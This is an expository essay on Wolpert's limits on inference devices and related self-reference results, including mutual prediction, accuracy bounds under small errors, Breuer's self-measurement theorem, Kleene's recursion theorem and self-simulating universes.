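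The device need not act at random for setup 1 to lead to different answers in a and c, because X describes only how the device starts out, and the rest of the history can affect its answer. For example, a thermometer set up the same way on two mornings can show different temperatures.

Setup 2 gives the right answer only because it never occurs together with the value 2, so the device can answer no without finding anything out. This still counts as success under Wolpert's definition.

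### A question about the device's own answer

The first theorem is that every device fails to infer at least one quantity. To prove it, let the quantity be the device's own answer, Y. This has two possible values, so weak inference requires a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" The right answer is yes when Y = −1 and no when Y = 1, so it is always −Y. The device therefore needs a setup in which

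Y(u) = −Y(u)

Since Y is either 1 or −1, no history satisfies this. If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no. If it answers no, it is also wrong because its answer is no, so it should have answered yes.

This is the equation P = not-P again, but here the negation comes from the wording of the question, so nobody has to reveal the answer or build a machine that contradicts it.

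Wolpert shows how to turn this into a question about the future. Suppose the universe is deterministic and the device gives its answer at eleven o'clock. The possible states of the universe at eleven divide into those in which the device's screen shows "yes" and those in which it shows "no". Under the laws of physics, each "yes" state leads to a particular state at noon, and we call the set of these noon states H. At nine o'clock, we ask the device whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it answers yes at eleven, the universe will be inside H at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe will be outside H, so that answer is wrong too.

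The last step also requires that two different states never develop into the same later state, a condition that Newton's laws meet in ordinary cases. Otherwise, a "yes" state and a "no" state at eleven might lead to the same state at noon, which would then belong to H, and the answer "no" could be correct. The condition ensures that the universe at noon always carries some trace of the answer, even if somebody has switched the device off and the trace is only a slight difference in the motion of the air.

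Wolpert adds that loading the correct answer into the device beforehand would not help, because the device would still display the wrong answer even with the right one in its memory.

A second demon might be able to answer the question that the first cannot answer correctly, just as a bystander could say which light the box would flash. But no team of demons can answer every question. Suppose Laplace recruits a demon for each question that the others get wrong, and an overseer to choose the right demon each time. The team is itself an inference device, whose setup consists of the members' setups and the overseer's, and whose conclusion is the overseer's final answer. It cannot correctly answer the question "Is the team's final answer no?" If Laplace recruits another demon for that question, he has a new team with a new final answer, and he can ask the same question about that answer.

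### Two devices that try to infer each other

Wolpert's second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. Neither device has to answer a question about itself. One device infers another if it weakly infers the other's answer. Two devices are distinguishable if, for each pair of setups, one from each device, U contains a history in which both occur.

Call the devices Bob and Alice, with setup functions X and X′ and conclusion functions Y and Y′. Suppose each infers the other. Then Bob has a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer yes?", so that Y = Y′ whenever he is in it. Alice has a setup x′ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer no?", so that Y′ = −Y whenever she is in it. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a history in which Bob is in setup x and Alice is in setup x′. In that history

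Y = Y′ = −Y

which is impossible. At least one of the two guarantees must therefore be false. The four possible pairs of answers show what happens when Bob and Alice face these two questions together.

| Bob: "Is Alice's answer yes?" | Alice: "Is Bob's answer no?" | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Bob |
| yes | no | Alice |
| no | yes | Alice |
| no | no | Bob |

Exactly one of them is right in every case, even though each question has a straightforward answer and an onlooker outside the pair could answer both correctly.

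The theorem does not determine which device will fail, and one may be able to infer the other. Wolpert gives an example using a rectangular grid with a purple and a yellow particle at each location. Each location represents a possible history, and each particle's spin is either up or down. The purple device's setup is the row and its answer is the purple particle's spin, while the yellow device's setup is the column and its answer is the yellow particle's spin. The two devices are distinguishable because every row crosses every column.

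Suppose the two spins agree at every location in row 1 and are opposite at every location in row 2. Then the purple device can infer the yellow one, using row 1 to answer "Does the yellow spin point up?" and row 2 to answer "Does it point down?" To infer the purple device, the yellow one would need a column in which the spins agree everywhere and another in which they are opposite everywhere. But no column can have opposite spins everywhere, because every column crosses row 1, where the spins agree. This holds for a grid of any size.

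The theorem requires the devices to be distinguishable. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, and their answers always agree when it is in position 1 and always differ when it is in position 2. In position 1, each device correctly answers "Is the other's answer yes?", and in position 2, each correctly answers "Is the other's answer no?" So each infers the other. There is no contradiction because the switch never sets one device to the first question and the other to the second.

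A less obvious exception involves three devices, each pair of which is distinguishable. The first can infer the second, the second the third, and the third the first. This can happen only if two of the setups together restrict the remaining one. For example, the third device might always be in setup 1 when the other two have matching setups and in setup 2 when they do not. Wolpert proved that such a circle, whatever its length, is impossible if all the setups can vary independently at once.

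This independence is compatible with determinism. The initial state of a deterministic universe fixes how both Bob and Alice start out, and the theorem requires only that some possible initial state leads to each combination. Wolpert suggests informally that a device has free will if the setups of all the other devices never restrict its own. Two beings with free will in this sense cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. But this is a very weak notion of free will, since two thermostats in separate houses could have it.

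### Emulating another device

Weak inference requires a device to get another's answer right in at least one setup for each question. Strong inference also requires it to work out what the other device would answer however that device was set up. Wolpert modelled this on the universal Turing machine, a program that can run any program on any input. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setup of device 2 and each of the two questions about its answer, device 1 has a setup that forces device 2 into that setup and guarantees that device 1 answers the question correctly.

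The forcing sounds odd because predictors do not usually control what they predict. Wolpert explains it with a test of whether one machine can emulate another that forecasts the weather. The tester feeds weather data into the second machine and checks whether the first correctly works out the resulting forecast. If the choice of data counts as part of the first machine's setup, that setup forces the second machine's setup.

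Strong inference is transitive, though weak inference is not always. If device 1 strongly infers device 2 and device 2 strongly infers device 3, then device 1 strongly infers device 3. Device 1 also weakly infers every quantity that device 2 weakly infers.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, and this time the proof does not require them to be distinguishable. Suppose two devices could strongly infer each other, and let x be any setup of the first device.

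1. The second device must have a setup x′ that forces the first into x and makes the second's answer the opposite of the first's.
2. The first device must have a setup x″ that forces the second into x′ and makes the two answers the same.
3. In any history where the first device is in x″, the second is in x′. By step 2 their answers are the same, and by step 1 they are opposite.

So at most one device could strongly infer all the others. Wolpert calls a device universal if it can do this and can also weakly infer every quantity under consideration. He jokingly called his results a "monotheism theorem". He also treats the same machine at a later time as a separate device, so a physical machine could be universal at only one moment. His results do not show that a universal device exists.

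### What the proofs do not use

Both demon theorems would hold even in a finite, classical universe without chaos or a limit on the speed of signals. They also hold however much computing power a device has. Even a device that could solve the halting problem could not correctly answer "Is your answer no?" The proofs use only the functions X and Y, the two possible answers and, for the second theorem, distinguishability.

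In an earlier paper, Wolpert also noted that chaos and quantum effects make a device wrong only some of the time, whereas a device is always wrong on the question about its own answer.

The proofs do not use the order of events either, so they cover observation and memory as well as prediction. In observation, someone sets up an instrument, the event happens, and the observer then answers a question about it. In memory, the event comes first, and someone later uses a record to answer a question about it. Both cases have a setup, a quantity and an answer, which are again functions of the whole history. According to Wolpert, this rules out an infallible instrument that could observe anything whatever, and a recording device that could do the same for the past. He also extended the theory to devices that control things.

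Even a question about yesterday can be impossible for a machine to answer correctly today, because in a deterministic universe yesterday's state determined today's answer. Let K be the set of yesterday's possible states that lead to a "yes" today, and ask the machine whether the universe was outside K yesterday. If it answers yes, the universe was inside K, and if it answers no, the universe was outside K, so both answers are wrong. This doesn't require today's answer to affect the past, because the question picks out yesterday's states by the answers they lead to.

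Because Wolpert's theorems assume nothing about a universe's laws, they cannot give the size of the limit in any particular universe. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, contrast Wolpert's approach with their own, which starts from a specific theory of classical particles. In their model, some observers can learn at most half of another system's variables. This figure holds only for those laws and for observers of that kind.

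### The earlier theorems about computers

Wolpert first reached the second theorem through a longer argument in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, a 2000 preprint whose results appeared in a physics journal in 2001. The preprint is about "physical computers" rather than inference devices. A physical computer has an input and an output, and the output includes both an answer and the question it answers. Wolpert included the question because an answer such as "3" means nothing without it.

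This leads to a limit that the later theory does not contain. Of any two computers, at least one cannot be asked every yes-or-no question about the other's output. Suppose Bob's computer can be asked any of ten questions. Its output names the question, so it has at least ten possible outputs. A yes-or-no question about that output assigns yes or no to each possibility, so there are at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such questions. If Alice's computer can be asked all of them, it has at least 1,024 possible outputs, and there are at least 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no questions about those. Bob's computer can be asked only ten. Larger computers have the same limit, because there are always more yes-or-no questions about a set of outputs than there are outputs, which Cantor proved even for infinite sets.

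Wolpert avoided this limit by considering only questions about the other computer's answer, not about which question it was answering. Two computers can each be asked all of these questions about the other, but he proved that two distinguishable computers cannot both answer them reliably. His proof uses the same pair of questions as the later one. One computer has to predict the other's answer, while the other has to predict the opposite of the first's answer.

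To apply the result to a single computer, Wolpert imagined a copy of it. If a computer could correctly predict every system outside itself, and the universe could also contain a copy whose input could vary independently, each would have to be able to predict the other, which the theorem forbids. Wolpert concluded that nobody can build a computer that is sure to process information faster than the universe does. The theorem allows astronomers' computers to calculate eclipses centuries ahead, but it rules out a computer that can make such predictions for every system, including computers like itself.

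The later theory is simpler because the output no longer includes the question, and a single device can be asked about its own answer. In the earlier paper, Wolpert needed two computers because he deliberately avoided relying on computers that could refer to themselves.

### Does so easy a proof refute Laplace?

Many readers at first find the result obvious. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says it "always seemed pretty obvious" to him that being part of the universe limits your predictions about it. He doubts that Laplace would have disagreed, but he allows that it is often useful to write out all of an idea's assumptions and work through what follows.

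In his 2017 paper, Wolpert calls some of the proofs, especially those of the demon theorems, "almost trivial", and says that the interest lies in what they imply for metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. An easy proof can still establish something important. Turing's proof that there is no perfect checker is also short once the definitions are in place. The more serious objection is about which questions the device cannot answer correctly.

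For the first theorem, the list of such questions can be very short. Wolpert describes an extreme device that has a different setup in every possible history and answers yes in only one, history h. He uses it to show that a device can infer any quantity with three or more values, but the same construction shows more. Suppose U contains at least three histories, and take any quantity.

- To ask whether the quantity has the value it takes in h, use the setup that occurs in h. The device answers yes, which is correct.
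- To ask about any other value, find a history besides h in which the quantity does not have that value, and use its setup. The device answers no, which is correct.

The second step fails only if the quantity has that other value in every history except h. In that case the quantity records only whether the actual history is h, which is also what the device's answer records. The device can therefore infer every quantity except its own answer, however its values are labeled. The first theorem guarantees that every device fails to infer at least one quantity, and some devices fail to infer only one.

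A reader of Lipton's blog remarked that few people would complain about a demon that predicted the stock market perfectly but could not handle paradoxical questions. The extreme device would be of little use to an investor, however, because it gains no new information. Its setup already singles out the whole history, and the definition counts safe answers, like those of setup 2 in the three-history table, as successes.

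Wolpert acknowledges that weak inference demands little of a device. The device need not understand the question, or even be working on the right one, as long as its answer is correct. It can make two mistakes that cancel out, as when a scientist misreads a faulty display and arrives at the truth. It can take any amount of time and answer after the event. Its parts may be scattered across space, and it may even be the entire universe. It also need not be able to combine its answers. A device that can tell whether a quantity is 1, and whether it is 2, may have no setup for telling whether it is one of those two values.

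In his view this makes the theorems stronger. Anyone who thinks that real prediction also requires understanding, a deadline or a physical mechanism can add those conditions to the definition. Any device that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so whatever is impossible under the looser definition is also impossible under the stricter one. This is correct, and it answers the suspicion that the theorems rest on an unfairly narrow idea of a predictor. But it does not answer the objection about the questions. The looser definition extends the result to more devices, and the question that each device cannot answer correctly may still be one that nobody would want to ask.

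It is also unclear whether the first theorem limits knowledge at all. Wolpert treats the ability to answer correctly as necessary for knowing something. But suppose a woman must reply yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?", and she decides to say no. Like the demon with the box of lights, she knows what will happen but cannot use her reply to state it correctly. So the first theorem shows only that a certain answer cannot appear in a certain place, not that there is a fact the device cannot know.

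The second theorem is harder to dismiss because what another machine will answer is an ordinary fact about the world, and somebody might have good reason to ask about it. Wolpert points out that this theorem covers a whole class of quantities, whereas the first needs one specially matched to each device. He also proved that if a device distinguishable from yours can infer yours, and the two devices' answers are not just versions of the same quantity, then there are at least three different yes-or-no quantities that yours cannot infer. But the second theorem forbids only mutual inference. It allows one machine to infer all the others, and it allows two machines to both predict the weather perfectly.

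The theorems refute a common extension of Laplace's idea, that a physical machine with enough data and computing power could be guaranteed to answer every question about its own universe. They also show that neither new physics nor a better computer could make this possible, which is less obvious than the paradox itself. Like the argument from the box, the theorems do not apply to a demon outside the universe, and Wolpert's own statements about Laplace are cautious. In 2007 he wrote that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", and in 2017 that whether Laplace was wrong depends on how precisely one interprets him.

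Wolpert's theorems don't seem to rule out a final theory of physics, although the physicist Philippe Binder, according to Scientific American, suggested that physicists looking for unified laws can hope for nothing better than a "theory of almost everything". A final theory would give the laws, and Wolpert's proofs allow a device to have all of them. In the example with the set H, the device can have a complete and correct theory of physics and still give the wrong answer about noon.

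Wolpert says that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer particular quantities rather than every possible one. They also seldom need a guarantee that covers every possible history, which is the kind of guarantee both theorems are about. He separately analyzed devices that may sometimes be wrong.

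## How much of the limit survives if small errors are allowed?

Wolpert's definition of weak inference requires a setup to give the right answer in every possible history, so a setup that is wrong in just one of a billion histories fails. A predictor that was right 99% of the time about everything, including itself and its rivals, would be close enough to Laplace's demon for almost any purpose, and neither theorem as stated rules it out.

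### Measuring accuracy

To work out how often a device is right, Wolpert gives each possible history a probability. He can do this even in a deterministic universe, where the probabilities can describe a scientist's uncertainty about which history is actual. Laplace understood probability in this way.

Since the device's answer Y and the right answer R are each 1 or −1, the product Y·R is 1 when the device is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. Wolpert's covariance accuracy takes each question about a quantity in turn, finds the setup in which the device scores best on it, and averages these best scores:

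accuracy = (1/n) × the sum over all values γ of maxₓ E(Y·R_γ | x)

Here n is the number of values the quantity can have, R_γ is the right answer to "Is the quantity equal to γ?", and E(… | x) is the average over histories in which the device is in setup x. An accuracy of ε means that the device answers correctly in a fraction (1 + ε)/2 of cases, averaged over the questions. An accuracy of 0 therefore means 50% correct answers, 0.5 means 75%, 0.98 means 99% and 1 means 100%. If every history has some chance of happening, an accuracy of 1 is the same as weak inference.

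The measure can overstate how well a device performs because it counts only the best setup for each question, however rarely that setup occurs. A device that is usually in a bad setup could score nearly 1 and still be wrong most of the time. The measure also overstates performance when a quantity has many possible values. With 100 values, a device that always answers no gets 99 of the 100 questions right and has an accuracy of 0.98, without finding out anything. An accuracy of 0 therefore means chance level only for quantities with two values, such as another device's answer.

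Wolpert considered using mutual information instead, a standard measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. He rejected it because a device that is always wrong would get the highest possible score. If a forecaster is always wrong about whether it will rain, listeners can learn the truth by reversing her forecasts, but the forecasts are still false.

### The device's own answer

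Tolerating errors makes no difference to the first theorem's question, "Is your answer no?" Either reply is wrong, so Y·R is −1 in every history. When the question is "Is your answer yes?", either reply is right, so Y·R is always 1. The average over the two questions is exactly 0, which is chance level, whatever the setups and probabilities are. A device allowed a 1% error rate on each question would still fail, because it is always wrong about the first.

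Answering at random does not help either. Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, make this point about a predictor inside an experiment whose controller reads each forecast and brings about the opposite result. Because the controller responds to the forecast the predictor actually produced, the forecast fails every time, however good the source of randomness.

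Randomness would help the predictor if its forecast stayed hidden from the controller. Suppose the controller knows only the probability r that the predictor says "yes", and brings about whichever result the predictor is less likely to name. The predictor is right with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. It can raise its success rate from zero to one half, the maximum, by tossing a fair coin.

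A predictor can still be right 99% of the time on a mix of questions. If one question in a thousand is "Is your answer no?", it can answer the other 999 correctly. Wani and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case, and that a predictor that must fail on a specially built experiment may be highly accurate on nearly all ordinary ones. They leave open how reliable a predictor can be when it only has to succeed with some probability.

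### Two devices that are nearly always right about each other

Allowing small errors weakens the second theorem much more than the first. Its proof needs only one possible history in which Bob's and Alice's questions clash, with Bob, say, asking whether Alice's answer is yes while Alice asks whether Bob's answer is no. The proof holds even if that history is extremely unlikely.

Wolpert shows how little this can matter with an example that has sixteen histories, one for each combination of two setups and two answers. Each device uses setup 1 for the question "Is the other's answer yes?" and setup 2 for "Is the other's answer no?" Eight of the histories have probability zero. The other eight are as follows:

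- In two histories, both devices are in setup 1 and their answers are the same. Each of these has probability a.
- In six histories, at least one device is in setup 2 and the answers are opposite. Each of these has probability b.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so 2a + 6b = 1 and a = (1 − 6b)/2. When Bob is in setup 1, Alice's answer matches his with probability a/(a + b), which makes his average score (a − b)/(a + b). When he is in setup 2, her answer is always the opposite of his, so he is always right and scores 1. His accuracy is the average of the two scores:

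½ × [(a − b)/(a + b) + 1] = a/(a + b)

The example treats both devices alike, so Alice's accuracy is the same. If b = 0.01, then a = 0.47 and each device has an accuracy of 0.47/0.48, or about 0.98. Averaged over the two questions, each is right about 99% of the time. A smaller b brings both accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. The devices remain distinguishable because every pair of setups still occurs in some history.

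This is why Wolpert says that probabilities make the second theorem "barely true". Two distinguishable devices still cannot both have a guarantee, but they can both come arbitrarily close. Wolpert also mentions a stricter measure that counts only the question on which a device does worst. Both devices in the example still score about 0.96 by that measure, so the result does not depend on averaging a hard question with an easy one.

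Small errors also undo one of Wolpert's positive results. If one device strongly infers another, and so can emulate it, it can also infer whatever the other infers. But an emulator of a 99% reliable forecaster need not be close to 99% reliable. He constructs a case in which the forecaster's accuracy is arbitrarily close to 1 and the emulator's is 0. The emulator copies the forecaster only in certain rare setups, and in those histories the forecaster does no better than chance.

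### The one-quarter bound

Wolpert recovers a strong limit by adding two conditions. The devices' setups must be statistically independent, so knowing Bob's setup doesn't help you predict Alice's. Each device must also have two setups and be equally likely to be in either. The product of the two accuracies is then at most 1/4.

His proof uses algebra, but one can also get the result by counting correct answers. Under these conditions, the two devices face the same kind of question half the time, either both "yes?" or both "no?", and both of them can be right. In the other half their questions clash, and exactly one of them is right. The average number of correct answers is therefore at most ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, so the two success rates add up to at most 150%. In terms of accuracy, the two figures add up to at most 1, and two positive numbers with a sum of 1 have a product of at most 1/4.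 (A device that uses one setup for both questions has an accuracy of 0, so it cannot break the bound.)

Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2, which means 75% correct answers. One way is for their answers to match when both are asked "yes?" and to be opposite in the other three cases. Each device is then always right about "no?" and right half the time about "yes?" They could also take turns being right when their questions differ, which would make each right 75% of the time on both questions.

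The limit on the sum is stricter than the limit on the product. If Bob is always right, the product limit would still allow Alice an accuracy of 1/4, or 62.5% correct answers, but the sum limit allows her only 0, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### Why the setups matter so much

Wolpert's near-perfect pair and the pair limited to 75% can follow the same pattern of answers, differing only in the probabilities of the four pairs of questions. The table applies that pattern to four cases, with b = 0.01 in Wolpert's example.

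| Bob's question | Alice's question | Their answers | Who is right | Wolpert's example | Even and independent | Even and linked | Uneven and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes? | yes? | same | both | 94% | 25% | 49% | 92.16% |
| yes? | no? | opposite | Alice | 2% | 25% | 1% | 3.84% |
| no? | yes? | opposite | Bob | 2% | 25% | 1% | 3.84% |
| no? | no? | opposite | both | 2% | 25% | 49% | 0.16% |
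| **Accuracy of each** | | | | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The middle two cases show the effect of correlation. In both, each device faces each question half the time, but when something links their setups so that they usually face the same question, their accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

The last column shows that independence alone is not enough for a strong limit. Each device faces "no?" only 4% of the time, independently of the other, and both still reach 0.96. Wolpert contrasts his example with the case of independent setups, but his general formula also covers uneven setups, and here it gives a limit of about 0.92 on the product of the accuracies. The figure of 1/4 depends on the even split as well as on independence.

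In all four cases, the limit depends on how often the questions clash, since every clash produces one wrong answer. If the questions clash a fraction c of the time, the two devices' success rates cannot add up to more than 2 − c. Both can be right 99% of the time only if they clash at most 2% of the time. In Wolpert's example they clash 4% of the time, so each is right 98% of the time. The 99% figure for covariance accuracy is higher because that measure gives the rare question as much weight as the common one. If neither device ever had to answer "Is the other's answer no?", both could always be right by giving the same answer.

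Two parties should rarely clash when a shared cause sets them both up, because they rarely face opposite questions. Examples are two copies of a program that a scheduler starts with the same instructions, or two weather services that take their questions from the same client. Game theorists have studied a more extreme link. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes a proposal by Dupuy in which players predict each other correctly in every possible world, so that if one had chosen differently, the other would have predicted that too. Under this proposal, the players' choices are no longer independent of the predictions.

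Rivals who prepare in secret, whether companies, armies or AI systems, are closer to the independent case. Some rivals also have opposite aims. A goalkeeper facing a penalty wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. Exactly one of them guesses correctly on each kick, so their success rates at guessing the side add up to 100%.

Economists and computer scientists study the same conflict in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a 2001 result by Foster and Young about players who try to learn each other's behavior when small random amounts have been added to their rewards. A rational player chooses at random only if both options seem exactly equally good, and the random amounts make such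 a tie almost impossible. So each player makes a definite choice, and an opponent who had learned to predict it would exploit it. Foster and Young concluded that the players almost certainly never learn to predict each other. The argument does not work for the agents that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* itself considers, whose beliefs include all probabilistic Turing machines. It does suggest that when two parties want opposite things, failures of prediction aren't confined to rare, specially built cases.

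### Is this an uncertainty principle?

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a law of quantum mechanics, applies to pairs of properties such as a particle's position and momentum. If σₓ and σₚ are the spreads of the results one would get by measuring each, then σₓσₚ is at least ħ/2, where ħ is a constant of nature. *Inferring the Limits on Reality* (Ananthaswamy, 2015) quotes Wolpert as saying that his product rule "looks very much like the uncertainty principle", and reports that he had a $50,000 grant to find out whether the connection could be tightened. Such a connection might help explain where quantum uncertainty comes from.

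Heisenberg's rule and Wolpert's both limit a product, so doing better on one side can mean doing worse on the other, and better instruments do not remove either limit. But Heisenberg's rule sets a minimum for the product of two uncertainties, whereas Wolpert's sets a maximum for the product of two accuracies. As σₓ shrinks towards zero, σₚ must therefore grow without bound. Under Wolpert's rule, Bob can make no errors at all while Alice does no worse than chance, so the product of their error rates can be zero.

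The numbers also have different origins. Heisenberg's bound of ħ/2 holds for every quantum state of a particle, and ħ has the same value everywhere. The bound of 1/4 depends on the assumption that two devices face two questions evenly and independently, and it almost disappears when that assumption fails. It also concerns two devices' answers about each other, while Heisenberg's bound concerns two properties of one particle.

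Wolpert acknowledges part of this gap. His theory has no measure of distance or time, so he says nobody can yet formulate a counterpart of Heisenberg's principle in it. In 2017 he still listed the connection as future work and suggested adding a measure of how far a device's claim is from the truth. For now, the resemblance is a reason to look for a link, but not evidence that quantum uncertainty arises from the limits on inference devices.

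## Can a predictor know the whole world, itself included?

Wolpert's theorems are about the answers a device can give. Laplace's demon also has complete data about the world. A predictor inside the world has trouble holding such data, even before it answers any questions, because whatever it stores the data in is part of the world it is trying to describe.

Reviewing Karl Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith recalled that Laplace's argument had totally persuaded him when he was about sixteen. He later rejected it because, he thought, no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information. But a small object can sometimes hold a complete description of a large one. The phrase "a billion zeros in a row" fits on a scrap of paper and describes the zeros completely. So whether part of a universe can describe the whole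 depends partly on which states the universe might be in.

### One bit inside two

Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

The complete state of a system, s, includes the state of any observer inside it. Deleting everything about the rest of the system from s leaves the observer's own state, R(s), which physicists call a restriction. The observer's conclusions at a given moment depend only on R(s), because the observer has no other information. If two different states s and s′ have the same restriction, the observer therefore reaches the same conclusions in both. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in these terms and adds that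 at least one such pair exists, except in trivial cases.

The smallest example is a system of two bits, one of which is the observer. An outside observer with two bits of its own can look at both bits of the system.

| Other bit | Observer's bit | States the observer's bit leaves open (other bit first) | What the outside observer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 00 |
| 1 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 10 |
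| 0 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 11 |

The whole has four states and the observer has only two, so the observer cannot have a different state for each state of the whole. Adding memory doesn't help, because it enlarges the observer and the whole together. If m bits remain outside, each state of the observer is compatible with 2ᵐ states of the whole. The proof also applies to infinite systems, because it requires only two possible states of the whole that agree inside the observer and differ outside.

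The observer can sometimes learn the state of the whole by relying on its history. Suppose its bit starts at 0 and the laws of physics then copy the other bit into it. The two bits match, so anyone who knows the law and the starting point can read the state of the whole from the observer's bit alone. Breuer's theorem rules out a measurement that works whatever state the whole is in. It allows this one because the copying leaves only two of the four states possible.

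This also limits the inhabitant of Dorst's grid universe, who visits every cell and works out the total state at some past moment. A record of a million cells fits into a smaller memory only if the pattern is regular enough to compress. The inhabitant could therefore store the total state in some possible histories of the grid, but not all.

The outside observer in the table knows the complete state of the two-bit system, but not of the larger system that includes itself. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, notes that a second observer can observe the first but then faces the same problem. He also uses a diagonal argument to prove that every observer has some yes-or-no properties of its own that it cannot observe perfectly. His proof treats an observation as an interaction that leaves "yes" or "no" as a property of the observer. The observer inside the two-bit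 system, by contrast, lacks information about the other bit rather than about itself.

When an apparatus measures a quantum particle, the two together may enter a superposition that includes both possible results. This differs from an ordinary case of one result or the other because it has additional mathematical terms, called interference terms. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, argued that the apparatus, being part of the joint system, cannot determine whether that system has these terms, and may systematically register a superposition as a definite result. An experimenter outside could, in principle, test for the interference terms. Physicists call this situation Wigner's friend, after a thought experiment in which one physicist makes a measurement in a closed laboratory and another describes the whole laboratory from outside.

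### Popper's self-describing predictor

Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot complete an up-to-date description of itself. Izolda Takács (2025) reports that he derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel.

A machine that keeps a diary of its memory, stored in that same memory, shows the difficulty. When it finishes an entry listing everything in its memory, the list leaves out the entry itself, which is now in memory too. The machine can add a second entry describing the first, but then the second is missing. A faster machine shortens the delay, but the diary always lacks a description of its latest entry.

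According to the London Review of Books, Popper thought the view that the whole future already exists could not be refuted, and wanted to show only that it does not follow from science, even Newtonian science. He did not conclude that some events lack causes. Someone who wants a forecast of a given accuracy needs to know how accurately to measure the present, and Popper also argued that this question has no answer because of what physicists now call chaos.

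A theorem from 1938 shows that a machine can contain a complete description of itself, although the diary argument seems to rule this out.

### A program that contains its own text

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the second recursion theorem. In practice, it means roughly that a program can access its own text and use it in a computation, as *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) puts it. This sounds impossible for the same reason as the diary. If a program stores its text as a quotation, the quotation makes the program longer, so it must quote the quotation as well, and so on.

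The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The quotation doesn't contain a smaller one, because the person following the instruction supplies the smaller one. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

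Kleene's theorem covers much more than printing. Let f be any computable rule that turns every program text into another program text. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). In symbols, φₑ = φ_f(e), where φₑ stands for what program e computes. For a quine, let f(x) be the program that prints x. The theorem then supplies an e that behaves like the program that prints e. The proof takes three steps:

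1. For any program text x, let d(x) be the program that runs x on its own text, treats the output as a new program, and runs that.
2. Let v be the program that turns any text x into f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on its own text, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e). It then runs f(e), so it behaves exactly as f(e) does.

Like Turing's contrarian, Kleene's construction runs a program on its own text, but it uses the result unchanged instead of reversing it, so it produces a solution rather than a contradiction. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone built a computer. John von Neumann later designed a machine that builds a copy of itself from a description, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both his machine and the quine as direct consequences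 of the theorem.

A machine can therefore contain its complete design, but it may not be able to discover that design by examining itself. Svozil's *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* attributes to von Neumann a distinction between a passive description, which somebody outside gives to the system, and an active one, which the system obtains by inspecting itself. A system can simulate itself if it is given a passive description. In general it cannot obtain an active one, partly because no algorithm can always work out the rule behind a machine's behavior by watching it.

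The theorem also leaves the diary argument largely intact, because a program's text is different from its state. The state includes everything in memory and the step the program has reached, and it keeps changing as the program runs, while the text stays the same. A chess program can hold its own source code and work out what it would do in any position, but the code alone doesn't show which position the program is now evaluating.

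### A universe that simulates itself

*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) applies Kleene's theorem to the state of a whole universe. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on someone's computer, and Wolpert asked whether that computer could be inside the universe it simulates.

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, and time into steps. The function g(t, w, n) gives the state of the whole universe after t steps if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. He makes two main assumptions. The first, the physical Church–Turing thesis as he defines it, is that a Turing machine can calculate g. The second, the reverse thesis, is that the computer in the universe can run any program, so its memory must always be able to grow. He does not claim that our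 universe satisfies either.

The obvious objection is an infinite regress. A simulation of the universe would include the computer, which would be running a simulation that included the computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concluded from an argument of this kind that no computer, however powerful, could simulate a universe from within. Wolpert proved otherwise for universes that meet his assumptions. For every time t there is a program n* that, given the environment's starting state w, eventually stops and outputs

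g(t, w, n*)

The program n* does the calculating and also appears in the formula. It calculates the state at time t of the universe in which it is running, including the contents of the computer's memory at that time. Kleene's theorem makes this possible by letting the program use its own text.

A computer that works step by step towards a fixed time simulates only finitely many levels of copies, although Wolpert writes of an infinite regress. Suppose the computer needs ten steps to simulate one step of the universe, and we ask for the state after 1,000 steps. By step 1,000, the simulated computer has simulated only 100 steps. The computer inside that one has simulated ten, the next has simulated one, and the next has not finished any.

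In this example the real computer finishes after about 10,000 steps, long after the moment it was asked about. Wolpert proved that such an answer is always late. Suppose the computer had finished by time t and kept its answer. Its memory at time t, call it n, would then hold a description of the whole universe at time t, consisting of the environment's state w and the memory n itself:

n = ⟨w, n⟩

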